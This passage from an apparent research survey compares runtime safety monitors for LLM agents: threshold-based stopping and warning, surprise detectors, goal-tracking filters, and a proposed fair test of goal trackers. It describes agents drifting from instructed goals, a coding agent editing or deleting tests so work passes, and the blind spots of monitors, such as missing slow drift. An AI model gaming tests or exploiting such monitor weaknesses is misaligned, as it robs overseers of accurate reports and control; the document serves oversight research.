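| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

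Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by about two thirds, and the agent still completed most of the tasks it completed without warnings. The strictest stopping rule made the agent much safer, but its main drawback was that it made the agent less useful.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, driving software that is not based on a language model. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The false-alarm rate rose to 75 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7, which also gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

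ProbGuard predicts harmful states without inferring the agent's goal. If an agent leaves the stove on, the monitor gives the same warning whether the agent forgot about it or wants to start a fire. This is enough when an expert can describe the harm in observable terms. For the coding agent, one such state might be "the deletion of a check is about to enter the main code", and predicting it would avoid many of the difficulties of inferring a goal. But the monitor can only predict the kinds of harm that someone has defined in advance.

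### Accumulating surprise

Surprise-based detectors learn what normal runs look like and raise an alarm when a run becomes hard to predict, so they need no list of goals or unsafe states. The goal filter already computes a suitable measure of surprise, −ln cₜ, where cₜ is the probability the model assigned to the latest action. The first test edit in the worked example has a surprise of 2.7 nats.

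Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tracks three channels: the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action, such as the tool used and any error. For each channel, a small recurrent network predicts the next step, and a CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors. The alarm uses the highest of the three totals because an average could hide a change in a single channel. Removing the uncertainty channel made practically no difference, so the method may also work for an observer who has only the log.

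The project collected 2,823 agent runs, many with failures that Dubey introduced deliberately. The detector caught between 66 and 86 percent of sudden goal changes in four of five sets of runs. Every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow goal drift. The Kalman filter and the self-adjusting control limits described earlier have the same weakness.

The detector also depended heavily on the agent it was calibrated for. When calibrated on a Qwen model and applied to a Llama model, it had an AUROC of 0.527, close to chance, and flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

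Simple checks did better than the surprise detector in one comparison. They recomputed the total in the agent's answer from its tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the surprise detector caught 54 percent and flagged 11 healthy runs. Such checks require a task with a verifiable answer. Hidden tests would do the same job for the coding agent, though usually only after it has finished.

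### A fair test of a goal tracker

None of these results shows whether a DBN can track an agent's goal. A fair test needs logs from agents whose goals are known at every step. Researchers could produce these logs by giving agents instructed goals in a sandbox and replacing the instruction at a random point in some runs. The monitors would receive the tool calls and results but not the instructions. Some projects should contain faulty tests, so that an agent with goal A also has a reason to edit the tests.

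Telling an agent to pursue a goal doesn't guarantee that it will adopt it. When Menon and colleagues told agents to pursue low emissions for a while and then return to profit, most models sometimes drifted from the goal they were supposed to be pursuing, often in both phases. The researchers would have to check the agent's work, for instance with hidden tests, and report separately on runs where it didn't follow the instruction.

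Known switching times are still better than asking people when they would have intervened. In earlier work, Modgil found that three trained annotators agreed on this only slightly more than chance. The switching times should also be random, because a monitor could do well on predictable times without learning anything about the agent. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the decisive error was correct in 67 to 96 percent of their failed runs, because of how the labels were defined.

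The researchers should fit each monitor on some tasks and model versions and test it on others. Dubey's results show how much this could matter, as do the differences between successive models in the logs that Li and Wang analysed. But results are not always worse on new agents. The best method in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* identified the right goal 36 percent of the time halfway along the path, for both familiar and new agents.

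Such a test should report at least the following:

- the Brier score at each step, compared with that of a constant forecast;
- how often the agent has goal B when the belief is near 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9;
- the delay after a switch and the share of switches missed, with every monitor set to the same false-alarm rate per run;
- the share of alarms that would be true if only 1 run in 100 or 1 in 1,000 went wrong.

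Scores from the end of a run can't replace scores at each step. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' stated confidence distinguished success from failure only near the end. Compared with the first 70 percent of the run, it rose by an average of 15 points in correct runs and fell by 6 in incorrect ones. A monitor with the same pattern would be accurate only when it was too late to prevent much.

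The filter also needs to be compared with strong baselines. One is a classifier trained on the same labelled logs that sees only the last ten or so actions. If it does as well as the filter, the transition model adds little. Another is a language model that reads the whole log so far and gives a probability for each goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models in a similar role, and also describes a less compute-intensive method that counts landmarks, the actions that any agent with a given goal must eventually take.

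The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, a judge labeled 99 percent of runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance. In Dubey's test, a judge identified all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 percent of cases with corrupted context. For the coding agent, a language model would have an important advantage over the four-action filter because it could read the content of each test edit.

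No published study appears to have run this full test with language-model agents. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 248 runs of desktop, financial and medical tasks. In 81 of them, the agent departs from its task at a marked step. In another 87, each step looks consistent with the task, but the agent relies on weak evidence, leaves required work undone or continues after finishing. A language model turns each step into structured facts, and fixed formulas then track how far the run has moved from the agent's permitted role, its assigned goal and the available evidence.

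With the two larger language models, the monitor scored above 93 percent on the marked departures in every domain, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It flagged at most 4.2 percent of normal runs. Results on the other 87 runs ranged from 0 to 98.4 percent, with a median of 18.2 percent. A false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent would still be too high for rare failures. If 1 run in 1,000 went wrong, only about 2 percent of alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every bad run.

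The monitor tracks deviation from one assigned task and doesn't assign probabilities to different goals, so He and colleagues could not test whether such probabilities were calibrated. The runs averaged only 7.9 steps, and the main results count an alarm at any step as a detection, without measuring the delay. Three of the monitors used for comparison were language-model judges designed to look for safety risks. The researchers kept the judges' default setups, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model would do if asked which goal the agent was pursuing.
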